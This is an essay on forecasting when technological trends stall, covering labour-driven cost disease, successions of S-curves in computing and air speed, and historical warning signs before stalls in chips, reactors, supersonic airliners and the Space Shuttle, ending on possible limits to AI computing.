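Most technologies combine manufactured parts, which often get cheaper, with labour, which often doesn't. Suppose a product costs 100. Parts account for 80 and fall by 20% a year, while labour accounts for 20 and rises by 2% a year. After *t* years the total is

$$C(t) = 80 \times 0.80^t + 20 \times 1.02^t$$

| Year | Parts | Labour | Total | Labour's share |
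|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 20% |
| 5 | 26.2 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 46% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 24.4 | 33.0 | 74% |
| 16 | 2.3 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 92% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 29.7 | 30.6 | 97% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 36.2 | 36.3 | nearly 100% |

The total falls by almost 16% a year at first, but by less than 4% by year ten. It reaches its minimum, just below 30, after about 16 years and then rises. Neither trend has changed. The parts are still improving at the original rate, but they have become so cheap that further improvement has little effect on the total.

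With separate figures for parts and labour, a forecaster could have predicted the slowdown in year zero. Someone who saw only the total cost might fit an S-curve to it and look for a physical limit. Labour's growing share is a useful warning sign because it appears years before the total stops falling. The forecast fails if somebody finds a way to do the work in fewer hours.

A typical American home rooftop solar system cost about $4.20 a watt in 2023, and the solar modules accounted for only about a tenth of that. Since 2013, system prices have fallen by a smaller percentage than module prices. Large solar farms cost less than half as much per watt as home systems, partly because a crew can install thousands of identical panels on one site.

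Cost disease can't account for all of the difference between the price of a module and the price of an installed rooftop system. Installers also pay for sales staff, permits and other equipment, and they need a profit. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared home systems installed in the United States and Germany in 2011. American crews needed about 75 hours of work per system and German crews about 39. Finding a customer cost American installers 69 cents a watt and German ones 7 cents. Both countries have high wages, so the main difference was how much work each system took.

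### Building sites that became less productive

Productivity in American construction has fallen, which is worse than the zero growth that would fit Baumol's theory well. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated in 2023 that output per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Output per worker in the whole economy roughly doubled over the same period.

If construction pay had kept up with output in the rest of the economy, the labour cost of a building would have risen by a factor of 2/0.6, or 3.3. If we divide that increase using logarithms, as in the concrete wall example, about 58% of it is cost disease, caused by progress elsewhere, and the other 42% comes from the decline within construction.

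The decline may be partly an error in the statistics. If a new house has better insulation and wiring than an old one, statisticians may record some of the improvement as a price increase and so undercount output. Daniel Garcia and Raven Molloy, economists at the Federal Reserve, found such errors in the figures for houses, but construction remained well behind most other industries after they corrected them. Goolsbee and Syverson looked at the number of homes built per worker, which doesn't depend on price statistics, and also found no sign of healthy growth.

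Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues partly blame land-use rules for low productivity in construction. These rules make large housing projects hard to get approved, so builders work on small ones and stay small. Building firms with more than 500 employees produce about four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20. Large firms may also get the easier projects, so merging small firms wouldn't necessarily quadruple their output per worker. But the comparison suggests that much building work could become more productive with existing methods.

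Factory-built housing is the obvious way to escape cost disease, because it moves labour from the building site to a production line, but it hasn't been easy in practice. Katerra, an American factory-built housing company founded in 2015, raised about $2 billion and went bankrupt in 2021. Factory owners have to pay for their equipment whether or not anyone is building, and demand for new housing rises and falls sharply.

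### The same subway at ten times the price

Underground railways are a good test of how much wages matter, because many rich cities build them with similar machines. The first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway, which opened in 2017, cost about $4.5 billion for 2.9 kilometres, or more than $1.5 billion per kilometre. The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, estimated that this was 8 to 12 times the cost of a comparable line in cheaper places including Italy, Sweden and Istanbul.

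Labour makes up 40–60% of construction costs on such projects in the north-eastern United States, according to the group's interviews with contractors and cost estimators. In Sweden, where wages are also high, it makes up about 23%. Suppose a kilometre costs 10 in New York and 1 in a cheaper city, and that labour is half the cost in New York and a quarter in the cheaper city. New York then spends 20 times as much on labour (5 versus 0.25) and almost seven times as much on everything else (5 versus 0.75).

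New York's construction workers are well paid, but they don't earn 20 times as much as Swedish ones, so most of the difference in labour costs must come from hours worked. Higher wages also can't explain why New York spends so much more on everything else. The Transit Costs Project found that New York had dug much larger stations than it needed. At two of the three new stations, the excavation was more than twice as long as the platform, while cheaper cities dig little more than the platform's length. The group also blames overstaffing, designs that differ from one station to the next, and agencies with too few experts of their own to supervise consultants.

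Cost disease should affect Stockholm about as much as New York, since wages in both cities follow productivity in a rich economy. It can help explain why tunnels everywhere cost more than they did a century ago, but not why they cost ten times as much in some cities as in others today. An American forecaster who blamed high costs on wages alone would have expected costs to keep rising whatever the city did, and would have missed the savings that other rich cities had already shown were possible.

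## Does the overall trend survive when one technology stalls?

When processor clock speeds stopped rising in 2004, manufacturers could give buyers more processors instead of faster ones. A city that wants an underground railway has no such alternative and has to dig a tunnel, however expensive tunnels become. Successor technologies that work on different principles have also continued the improvement in computing several times. Some forecasters conclude that a stall in one technology matters little because a successor will take over, but the air speed record has had no such successor since 1976.

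### A chain of S-curves

Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, a *k* of 0.5 and an inflection point in year 10. Each successor has the same *k*, a ceiling ten times its predecessor's and, if it arrives on time, an inflection point ten years later. The table shows the best performance available from any of them.

| Year | Successors on time | Successors ten years late | No successor |
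|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 20 | 500 | 99 | 99 |
| 25 | 924 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |

If successor technologies arrive on time, performance grows by an average of 26% a year between years 10 and 30, even though every technology in the chain levels off. If they are late, progress almost stops for a decade, then resumes at the old pace but stays ten years behind where it would have been.

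In year 15 the frontier stands at 92 in all three cases, so we can't tell from its history which case we are in. But by then an on-time successor has reached 76, while a late one is still below 1, so we can identify the case from the successor's own performance.

The overall trend is exponential only because each technology's ceiling is ten times the last. If each ceiling were 100 higher than the last, successors that arrived on schedule would produce a straight line.

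### When is a design exhausted?

Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book supplied three of the series in Heninger's survey, offered a reason why single technologies level off. Engineers settle on a basic design and then refine it for decades. Sahal called such a design a "technological guidepost". TheoryHub, an online catalogue of academic theories, defines the term as a design that sets the direction of later innovation. Engineers refine the design largely by making it larger or smaller, and eventually its parts no longer suit its size. For example, if an object doubles in length, width and height, it weighs eight times as much, but the cross-section of its supports is only four times as large. Further progress then requires a new basic design.

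It is hard to tell from a flat record whether a design has reached this point. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies in computer printers, monitors, data storage and data transfer, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance rose in sharp steps separated by long flat periods. The paths of rival technologies crossed several times in some cases and never in others, contrary to the usual picture in which a new technology starts below the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead.

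Some of the steps are unavoidable because the best product on the market improves only when somebody launches a better one. A smooth S-curve could still describe the long-run trend. The repeated crossings are harder to reconcile with the usual picture. They mean a company can abandon an old technology during a flat period and then see it retake the lead.

### The curve also depends on what firms try

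A technology may level off because of firms' choices rather than physics. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Choosing Technology* that a new technology has a range of possible S-curves and that these choices help decide which one it follows. A firm that rushes a product to market improves quickly at first but levels off early, while one that explores for longer has less to show at the start but may reach a higher ceiling.

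The main example is two electric-car companies that both relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place accepted the batteries' short range and built stations where drivers could swap an empty battery for a full one. It launched in 2012, sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after investors had put in more than $1 billion. Tesla started with the Roadster, a luxury car whose buyers cared little about price, and used that experience to develop the mass-market Model 3. The cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018.

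Tesla didn't cause all of that fall. Laptop and phone makers had been buying these batteries since the 1990s, and the Roadster ran on laptop cells. The comparison explains why Tesla benefited from better batteries and Better Place didn't, but it explains less about why the batteries improved.

A laboratory experiment by Gustavo Manso and Florian Ederer, which Gans and colleagues also describe, isolates the effect of incentives. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could change its location, recipe and prices. Of those who earned a share of profits throughout, 40% found the best location, compared with 80% of those whose pay depended only on the second half. Everyone had the same opportunity, so the first group's lower success rate reflected too little searching.

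Longer exploration isn't always better. In the race to make human insulin with bacteria, Biogen chose the more scientifically interesting method, while Genentech built the DNA from materials it could buy. Genentech won and licensed its insulin to Eli Lilly. But early success can discourage further search, through the replacement effect that Arrow described for monopolists.

### From pencils to microprocessors

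Computing is the best-known example of a chain. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices, from hand calculation to personal computers. The cost of a standard calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. The table converts the paper's logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages.

| Period | Newest technology in use | Average yearly fall in cost |
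|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Mechanical and electromechanical calculators | under 1% |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | Transistors | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 46% |

In this record, new technologies appeared while older ones were still in use. The first transistor computers in the data date from 1956 and the last vacuum-tube machines from 1961. Microprocessors overlapped with older transistor machines for eight years. Even so, progress was uneven, and Nordhaus could not find the cause of a slowdown around the 1970s. The first row also shows that replacing a technology doesn't guarantee lower costs, since inventors replaced one kind of calculator with another for nearly a century and costs hardly moved.

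In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) generalized from this history. He counted five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that each follows an S-curve, but that the overall trend continues and even accelerates because better computers help engineers design their replacements and success attracts more money. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over.

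Kurzweil's chart shows computing speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, but Nordhaus found almost no progress in that period until the mid-1940s. Kurzweil used 49 "famous" machines, and machines tend to become famous by being unusually good. Nordhaus's early data are also poor, by his own account, but they give little support to the idea that a succession of technologies was already producing steady progress in 1910.

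### More processors instead of faster ones

The industry put several processors, or cores, on each chip and also turned to graphics processors (GPUs), which have many simple units working at once. Companies had developed GPUs to draw images for video games, where a chip can calculate many parts of the picture separately. From about 2010, researchers increasingly used them for machine learning.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured how this change affected costs. They used one set of tests for how long a computer takes to finish one task and another for how many tasks it completes in a given time. The table converts their logarithmic rates for ordinary processors, using the whole-number arithmetic tests.

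| Yearly fall in the cost of computing | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, many tasks | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Ordinary processors, single task | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Graphics processors | – | 28% (from 2006) | 17% |

From 2005 to 2022, work that users could spread across many cores became about 28 times cheaper, while single tasks became about six times cheaper. The 5% figure for single tasks is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In tests of the decimal arithmetic that scientists use, the cost of a single task rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that pandemic shortages and demand for powerful chips contributed.

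A formula named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl shows why extra processors can't fully replace faster ones. If a share *s* of a job has to run in sequence, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

When a tenth of a job is sequential, 16 processors make it 6.4 times faster, and even a million can't make it ten times faster. A processor 16 times as fast would have sped up the whole job. Users can partly escape this limit by taking on larger jobs, such as a weather forecast with a finer grid. Training an AI model suits GPUs because it repeats the same arithmetic on huge amounts of data.

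Whether the overall trend survived depends on what people compute. Coyle and Hampton combined ordinary processors and GPUs in a single index, but they had no data on how much people used each. Computing costs fell by about 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs made up 5% of the index by 2022, and by 17% a year if they made up half. Both rates are well below the 36% a year of 2000–2005.

AI chips have done better. The research group Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, which means the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by 33% a year. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

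These figures can also be used to check Kurzweil's prediction that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second by around 2023. The best value among the chips Epoch AI mentions works out at 3.6 million billion bit-operations a second for $1,000. Even if each bit-operation counts as a calculation, that is less than a fifth of the target. At 49% growth a year, the target would be met about four years late, or nearly ten if a calculation needs eight bits. Either error is fairly small for a forecast made in 2001. Kurzweil was less successful at predicting which technology would come next. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, were the obvious successor, but GPUs are still silicon chips.

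### Why nobody flew faster

The air speed record began as a similar chain, which Astral Codex Ten divides into propellers, turbojets and ramjets. In April 1939 a German propeller aircraft set a record of 755 kilometres per hour. At around that speed, a propeller's tips start to move faster than sound and waste much of the engine's power. The first jet flew four months later, and in 1945 a jet raised the record to 975.

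Heat also limits how fast turbojets can fly. Air heats up when an engine slows it down, and at the 1976 record speed of 3,530 kilometres per hour it reaches more than 400°C before any fuel burns. The turbine can withstand only a little more heat. A ramjet needs no turbine, because the aircraft's speed compresses the air. The American SR-71 spy plane, which set the record, had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed.

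Engineers had faster options. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane, carried its pilot at more than 7,200 kilometres per hour, though this didn't count for the record because a bomber had carried it into the air. In 2004 NASA flew a small uncrewed aircraft at nearly ten times the speed of sound for about ten seconds. It used a scramjet, which burns fuel without first slowing the air to below the speed of sound. But the trend stalled because nobody would pay for a faster successor to the aircraft already flying. Satellites had taken over much of the SR-71's work, and airlines didn't even want Concorde.

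### Trends chosen with hindsight

Part of the contrast between computing and air speed comes from what people chose to chart. A chart of clock speed would show a trend in computing that stalled, and a chart of air speed that included rocket planes would show one more technology extending the trend. Computation per dollar is a very broad measure, and Kurzweil and Nordhaus adopted it after a series of technologies had already improved it. A forecaster in 1900 might have charted the speed of adding machines and seen that trend end.

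Nordhaus also had to change tests, from simple addition to sets of programs that included chess and nuclear physics. The change seems to have distorted the index little. A colleague who timed basic arithmetic on a modern computer found it 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, close to the index's 410 billion. The index's calculations are sound, but the choice of measure still favours a trend that survived.

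A dataset may also leave out devices that fell behind. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) includes only GPUs that developers used to train major AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. A general-purpose chip that fell behind would rarely train a major model, so it would rarely appear. The series also shows theoretical peak performance, which real programs seldom reach.

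A fair test would use broad measures chosen without knowing whether successor technologies had arrived. Heninger's survey doesn't meet this standard because it favoured trends with sudden leaps, which successors often cause. That bias should make succession look more reliable than it is, yet plateaus in the survey still lasted 21 years on average. Progress often resumed, but many of these pauses would have seemed permanent to a firm or government planning ten years ahead.

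### Checking for a successor beforehand

A forecaster can ask whether a successor already works, whether some group of buyers will pay for its early versions, and whether it fits existing equipment.

| Successor | Working version | Early buyers | Fit with existing equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine, 1939 | In flight | Air forces at war | Good | Replaced propellers on fast aircraft |
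| GPU, early 2000s | On sale | Video-game players | Good, but other programs needed rewriting | Took over much parallel computing |
| Lithium-ion car battery, 2008 | On sale in laptops | Buyers of laptops and luxury cars | Fair, since drivers needed chargers | Made mass-market electric cars possible |
| X-ray lithography, 1980s | In laboratories | Very few | Poor, since it needed new masks and X-ray sources | Never took over |
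| Scramjet for crewed aircraft, 2004 | In brief test flights | None | Poor, since it needs another engine to get up to speed | Never took over |

These cases fit the checklist well, but that is weak evidence because their outcomes were known before anyone scored them. Kurzweil's 2001 essay offers a small test of prediction. It listed nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon, and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing as possible successors. Nanotube circuits already worked in laboratories. The essay's list omitted GPUs, which game players were already buying. Paying customers therefore seem to be a much better sign of a successor than a laboratory demonstration.

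The old technology's remaining progress matters too. If both technologies improve exponentially, the time until the new one catches up is

$$\text{years to overtake} = \frac{\ln(\text{old performance}/\text{new performance})}{g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}}$$

where each *g* is a logarithmic growth rate. Suppose the newcomer has a tenth of the old technology's performance and improves by 40% a year. If the old one has slowed to 5% a year, the newcomer overtakes it in eight years. If the old one is still improving by 25% a year, it takes 20, and investors may give up first. X-ray lithography had this problem, because optical machines kept improving while its backers waited for them to stall.

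## Which warning signs were visible before past stalls?

Some people who predicted a stall were right, sometimes years in advance, unlike the backers of X-ray lithography. What they wrote at the time is the best evidence of which signs they used, because anyone who explains a stall afterwards already knows which facts mattered. Warnings written before the stalls survive for chips, nuclear reactors, supersonic airliners and the Space Shuttle.

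### Moore's forecast of a slowdown

In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on the most complex chips would double every year for another decade, and it roughly did. In 1975 he worked out where the growth had come from. Solid State Technology's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) gives the yearly factors:

$$\underbrace{1.25}_{\text{smaller features}} \times \underbrace{1.20}_{\text{larger chips}} \times \underbrace{1.33}_{\text{cleverer design}} \approx 2$$

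Cleverer chip design mostly meant removing unused space, and by 1975 hardly any was left. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalls that the most complex chip then on sale, a charge-coupled device memory, already had its working parts packed side by side.

Without that factor, the count would grow by 1.25 × 1.20 = 1.5 times a year and double about every 21 months. Moore rounded the other two factors' contribution down to half of all progress and so forecast a doubling every two years. The Electrochemical Society Interface (2005) reports that chips averaged almost exactly that pace from 1975 to 2001. Moore thought the faster, unrounded rate fitted the record up to 1995 better.

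Moore expected yearly doubling to last another five years because he knew that Intel was about to announce larger charge-coupled memories. Engineers then discovered that radiation from the chips' own packaging was corrupting stored data. Charge-coupled devices were especially sensitive to it, so Intel never sold the new memories, and the slowdown began at once. Moore would have dated the slowdown more accurately if he had relied on his calculation instead of his inside information.

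### Heat warnings from inside Intel

In 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, told a conference that chips already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a hot plate and would soon match a nuclear reactor. In *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*, he expected each new generation to multiply capacitance by 0.7, voltage by only 0.8 and clock speed by 2. A processor's power use scales with capacitance × voltage² × clock speed, so each circuit would use 0.7 × 0.8² × 2 ≈ 0.9 times as much power as before. It would also take up half the area, so heat per square centimetre would rise by about 80%. Pollack concluded that power had replaced manufacturing as the main constraint.

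*Clock Rate versus IPC* (2000), by the university researchers Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, reached a similar forecast by a different method. It predicted that growth in clock speed would soon have to fall from 50% a year to between 12% and 17%. Designers had been raising speeds partly by doing less work in each step. A step on an Intel chip lasted 53 basic switching delays in 1992 but only 15 in 2000, and fewer than eight might be impossible. The industry's official roadmap nevertheless implied 13.5 gigahertz by 2014, which the team considered highly unlikely. The team's most cautious scenario gave 5 gigahertz, slightly more than the roughly 4 gigahertz at which ordinary processors ran that year.

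In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Pat Gelsinger of Intel (2001) correctly warned that chips on their current path would need far too much power for any practical use. In the same paper, he wrongly predicted speeds of 20 to 30 gigahertz in 2010. He had reason to be bold, because Intel had predicted in 1989 that processors would run at over 250 megahertz in 2000, and by then it was selling chips about six times as fast.

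The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported Gelsinger's warning that chips would be as hot as the sun's surface by 2015 if designs didn't change. Speakers from Sun and IBM made fun of it, according to The Register's *Chip designers vow to cool overheating Gelsinger* (2001), though Sun's own talk was largely about saving power. In April, Corcoran (2001) wrote that many of the problems could arrive within about four years, and clock speeds stalled after three and a half.

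It was still reasonable to doubt the warning at the time, because the industry had overcome heat problems before. Hot Chips' *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)* quotes Moore asking in 1965 whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components. Gelsinger's paper also describes how clock speeds levelled off in the mid-1980s until chipmakers switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses much less power. But in 2001 no comparable replacement was on sale.

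### Reactor costs, estimated and real

Early in 1975 The Harvard Crimson reported on a study by Irwin Bupp of Harvard Business School, Jean-Claude Derian of MIT and two colleagues. The researchers found that nuclear reactor costs were climbing "at alarming rates", mainly because public concern about safety had led to delays and design changes. They wrote that utilities might build far fewer reactors than planned if the trend continued. Derian stressed that they were assessing the present, not making a prediction.

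Officials saw the same cost increases but remained confident in nuclear power. Krymm's 1976 article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, *A New Look at Nuclear Power Costs*, shows official American estimates for a large reactor rising from $134 per kilowatt in 1967 to $720 in 1974. Much of that was inflation, but estimates had risen by 60–115% in real terms since 1969. Krymm concluded that nuclear power still had a considerable economic advantage in most situations. Forecasts based on information from governments put nuclear capacity outside the centrally planned economies at 1,700 to 2,000 gigawatts in 2000, but actual capacity that year was about 350 gigawatts worldwide.

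Bupp's team based its criticism on what finished plants had cost, while the American government relied on engineering estimates. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, explains that the estimators priced a plant's labour and materials under assumed rules, then added 10–15% for surprises. Real costs were rising by about 14% a year, so one year's increase could use up the allowance for a whole project.

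Charles Komanoff, an energy consultant, also made the most precise of these forecasts. Because nuclear fuel is cheap, a reactor could cost 20–40% more to build than a coal plant and still break even. The ratio of nuclear to coal construction costs rose from 1.05 in 1971 to 1.5 in 1978. In work that led to a 1981 book, Komanoff predicted a ratio of 1.75 to 2.65 for plants finished in the mid- to late 1980s. Bechtel, a leading reactor builder, projected 1.21 just before the Three Mile Island accident and 1.25 afterwards. By 1985 the ratio for the decade's plants was averaging 2.0 to 2.5. Komanoff assessed his own forecast, and its range was wide, but even the low end implied that new reactors would be more expensive than coal plants overall.

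Past costs were open to more than one interpretation. Lewis Perl, a consultant to the utilities, found the same steep rise in the 1970s but argued that it might be a temporary phase of a cycle. Komanoff had reason to expect the rise to continue, because regulators were still tightening the rules for reactors faster than those for coal plants.

### Supersonic airliners and the Space Shuttle

In 1963, after airliner cruising speeds had stayed about the same for five years, President Kennedy proposed a supersonic airliner. His proposal took its market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for the project. *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of the programme, adds that even the manufacturers competing for the contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets. Pan Am's options on six Concordes,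 which supporters cited, were weak evidence of demand because an option commits an airline to very little.

President Kennedy named three dangers that could justify ending the American supersonic airliner project, and all three appeared: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and an intolerable sonic boom. Boeing's movable wing proved too heavy, and the planned weight grew from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, which made the expected boom louder. In 1969 a government panel reported "a large element of doubt" about whether the aircraft could compete, and a second review by outside experts recommended cancellation. American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* mentions that Hendrik Houthakker, one of President Nixon's economic advisers, also challenged the plan. Nixon continued it anyway to keep the American lead in aviation, and Congress stopped it in 1971. Better forecasts would have made little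 difference, because both presidents had the warnings and were pursuing other goals.

The Space Shuttle was supposed to make reaching orbit much cheaper. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, NASA's goal in 1969 implied $1 million to $2.5 million per flight. NASA's *Space Shuttle*, from 1972, promised a vehicle that would be operational before 1980 and replace most other American rockets. Senator Walter Mondale asked the government's auditors to review NASA's claim that the shuttle would save $5.2 billion. They published their review as GAO's *Analysis of Cost Estimates for the Space Shuttle and Two Alternate Programs* (1973).

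The Space Shuttle would save money only if it flew often. In a 1970 RAND study, *The Space Shuttle as an Element in the National Space Program*, Shaver, Dreyfuss and colleagues saw long-term merit in the Shuttle but found that its immediate economic justification depended on the pace of the space programme. An early critic in Washington Monthly noted that NASA was projecting 580 launches in 12 years at $10 million each, at least four times the 1969 goal. The critic added up the costs of launches, payloads and extra vehicles and got $32.5 billion for a project advertised at $5.1 billion.

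Those 580 launches come to 48 a year. GAO's *Space Transportation* reports that by 1993 NASA expected six to eight a year. If a launch system's yearly costs are mostly fixed, flying seven times a year instead of 48 makes each flight almost seven times as expensive. RAND had identified the crucial assumption more than a decade before the first flight, but did not predict that it would fail.

### Six warnings side by side

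Progress in magnetic fusion also stalled. A fusion plasma has to be dense, hot and well insulated at the same time, so physicists track its "triple product", which is density times temperature times energy confinement time. Magnetic machines raised this figure rapidly until the 1990s, but that decade's record then stood for more than 25 years. The warning sign was the size and cost of the next machine, ITER, whose 1998 design would have cost around $10 billion. Congress pulled the United States out, the other partners asked for a design at half the price, and ITER was still under construction in 2026.

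| Measure | Likely cause of stall | Sign available | Date | Who saw it | What most forecasters said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Design savings ran out | No unused space on the densest chip | 1975 | Moore | Doubling every year |
| Processor clock speed | Heat | Power density rising with each generation | 1999–2001 | Pollack, Gelsinger | 10 gigahertz or more by about 2010 |
| Reactor construction cost | Changing rules, poor management | Finished plants far above estimates | 1975–1981 | Bupp and Derian, Komanoff | Nuclear power would stay cheaper than coal |
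| Airliner speed | Fuel cost, too few buyers | Market study found no economic case | By 1963 | Stanford Research Institute | Supersonic travel was the inevitable next step |
| Cost of reaching orbit | Few flights, weak competition | Savings depended on a launch rate nobody had funded | 1970 | Shaver and colleagues | Frequent flights at $10 million each |
| Fusion triple product | Cost of larger machines | Price of the next machine | 1998 | US Congress | A demonstration plant by about 2000, the aim of a 1980 American law |

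Outsiders weren't better forecasters than insiders. Independent analysts were right about reactors, but Intel's own engineers gave the clearest warnings about heat. The critics who were right mostly looked at something the headline trend left out, such as the unused space on a chip or the number of flights a year.

### The same signs as false alarms

Each sign also needs checking against technologies that kept improving. In some of the cases below, people could have seen the sign before the stall, but nobody is known to have forecast the stall from it.

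| Sign | Hit | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Little headroom | Chip design savings, 1975 | Optical lithography, late 1970s |
| Rising effort per gain | Fusion, 1998 | Chips, whose makers kept increasing their research for decades |
| Vanishing price premium | Airliners, after weak sales of the slightly faster Convair 990 | Disk drives, 1988, when desktop buyers had more capacity than they needed |
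| Unstable rules | American reactors, 1975 | Coal plants, whose new pollution rules proved much cheaper than officials assumed |
| One buyer | Space Shuttle, 1970 | Falcon 9, developed with NASA as a leading customer |
| Growing labour share | Live performance, as Baumol argued in 1967 | No clear case |
| No successor | Air speed record, 1976 | Optical lithography, 1995 |

Headroom was a useful warning sign for Moore in 1975 because unused space on a chip can't fall below zero. Twenty years later he wrote that he saw no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres, while admitting that "some of us" had said the same about one micrometre. Optical machines went on to print features well below both sizes. His later forecast depended on what lens-makers and chemists could achieve, which is much harder to know than how much of a chip is empty.

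Rising effort has produced especially persistent false alarms in the chip industry. Moore pointed out in 1995 that a typical production tool had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. He expected money to control the pace of progress, because the industry's sales couldn't keep growing faster than the world economy forever. But a more expensive process can still make cheaper transistors. If each silicon wafer holds twice as many as before and costs 40% more, each transistor costs 1.4/2 = 0.7 times as much, or 30% less. The Electrochemical Society Interface article uses this calculation to explain how chipmakers absorbed the increases. A forecaster therefore has to compare the rise in effort with the gain it produces. American utilities, by contrast, paid more for each new reactor without getting more electricity per kilowatt of capacity.

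Changing rules are a stronger warning sign when they force builders to alter half-finished plants. In the 1970s the Department of Energy assumed that pollution controls would raise the cost of coal plants about as fast as safety rules raised the cost of reactors. Coal plants did get more expensive, but the cost gap between coal plants and reactors kept widening.

It is hard to tell in advance that a technology has no successor, because the successor may already be on sale for another purpose, as graphics processors were. The lack of a successor also matters only if the old technology is near its end. Of the warning signs, a growing labour share has the least evidence as a predictor of particular stalls. Its arithmetic is simple, but there are hardly any dated forecasts to test it against.

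Cost estimates and schedules that keep getting worse are another possible sign. The projected cost of a Shuttle flight rose at least fourfold before NASA had built a Shuttle, and reactor cost estimates rose fivefold in seven years. But this sign can mislead too. Semiconductor Engineering wrote in 2014 that people had been calling extreme-ultraviolet lithography the next big thing in 2002 and that it kept being delayed, yet chipmakers now depend on it.

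### Why old warnings look better than they were

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. The people who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, and thought they would have expected it without being told.

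Between 1992 and 2000, the length of a processor's clock cycle fell from 53 switching delays to 15, or about 15% a year. At that rate, it would have reached a floor of eight delays four years later, in 2004, which is when clock speeds stalled. Every number in this calculation was available in 2000, but the calculation is much easier to pick out now that we know the answer. It also gets the cause partly wrong, because heat stopped the increase in clock speed before designers reached the floor.

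Studying only the technologies that stalled creates selection bias. Suppose that 50 out of 200 technologies stall within ten years, and that critics warn about 45 of those 50 and also about 90 of the other 150. A historian who looks only at the stalls will find that critics warned about 90% of them. Yet only 45 of the 135 technologies they warned about stalled, which is 33%, hardly higher than the 25% rate for all 200. The six cases above have this problem because each was chosen for having stalled. False alarms are also easier to forget, unless they come from a prominent source, such as the energy agency that kept predicting a plateau in solar power.

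### How far one sign should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change an estimate. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability of a stall divided by the probability of no stall:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{stall})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no stall})}$$

A warning sign's likelihood ratio is how often it appears before stalls divided by how often it appears when no stall follows.

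In Heninger's survey, periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. If the risk of a stall is the same every year, the chance of one within ten years is 1 − *e*^(−10/20), or 39%, which is odds of 0.65. A sign three times as common before stalls as before continued progress triples the odds to 1.95, raising the probability to 66%.

The starting figure is probably too high, because some of those periods were still running when the data ended. So the table also uses the survey's base rate of one stall for every 26 years of progress.

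| Likelihood ratio of the sign | Chance of a stall in ten years, at one per 20 years | At one per 26 years |
|---|---|---|
| No sign considered | 39% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 41% |
| 3 | 66% | 58% |
| 10 | 87% | 82% |

The absence of a warning sign is also evidence. If a sign appears before 60% of stalls and in 20% of other cases, its likelihood ratio is 3. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or one half, which lowers a 39% probability of a stall to about 24%.

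Two signs with a ratio of 3 would together multiply the odds by 9 only if they were independent. For reactors they weren't, because changing rules were one reason that finished plants cost more than expected. A forecaster who counted both signs in full would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

Researchers have rarely measured these ratios. The work on "ceiling pressure" in crops comes closest, but it compares how often yields stagnated with and without a closing gap, which is not the ratio used in Bayes' rule. No comparable work exists for reactors, rockets or processors. To measure a ratio, someone would have to choose technologies without regard to whether they later stalled, record which signs were visible at fixed dates, and then check which technologies stalled.

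## Could chips, power or data limit the growth of AI computing?

AI computing is still growing very fast, so early signs of a stall are more likely to appear in its inputs than in the trend itself. Training a model and running it for users both take chips, memory and electricity, and training also takes data and time. Several of these are already scarce. Some shortages only delay growth, because they end once suppliers build more factories or power plants. A shortage is a ceiling if it would remain however long suppliers had to respond.

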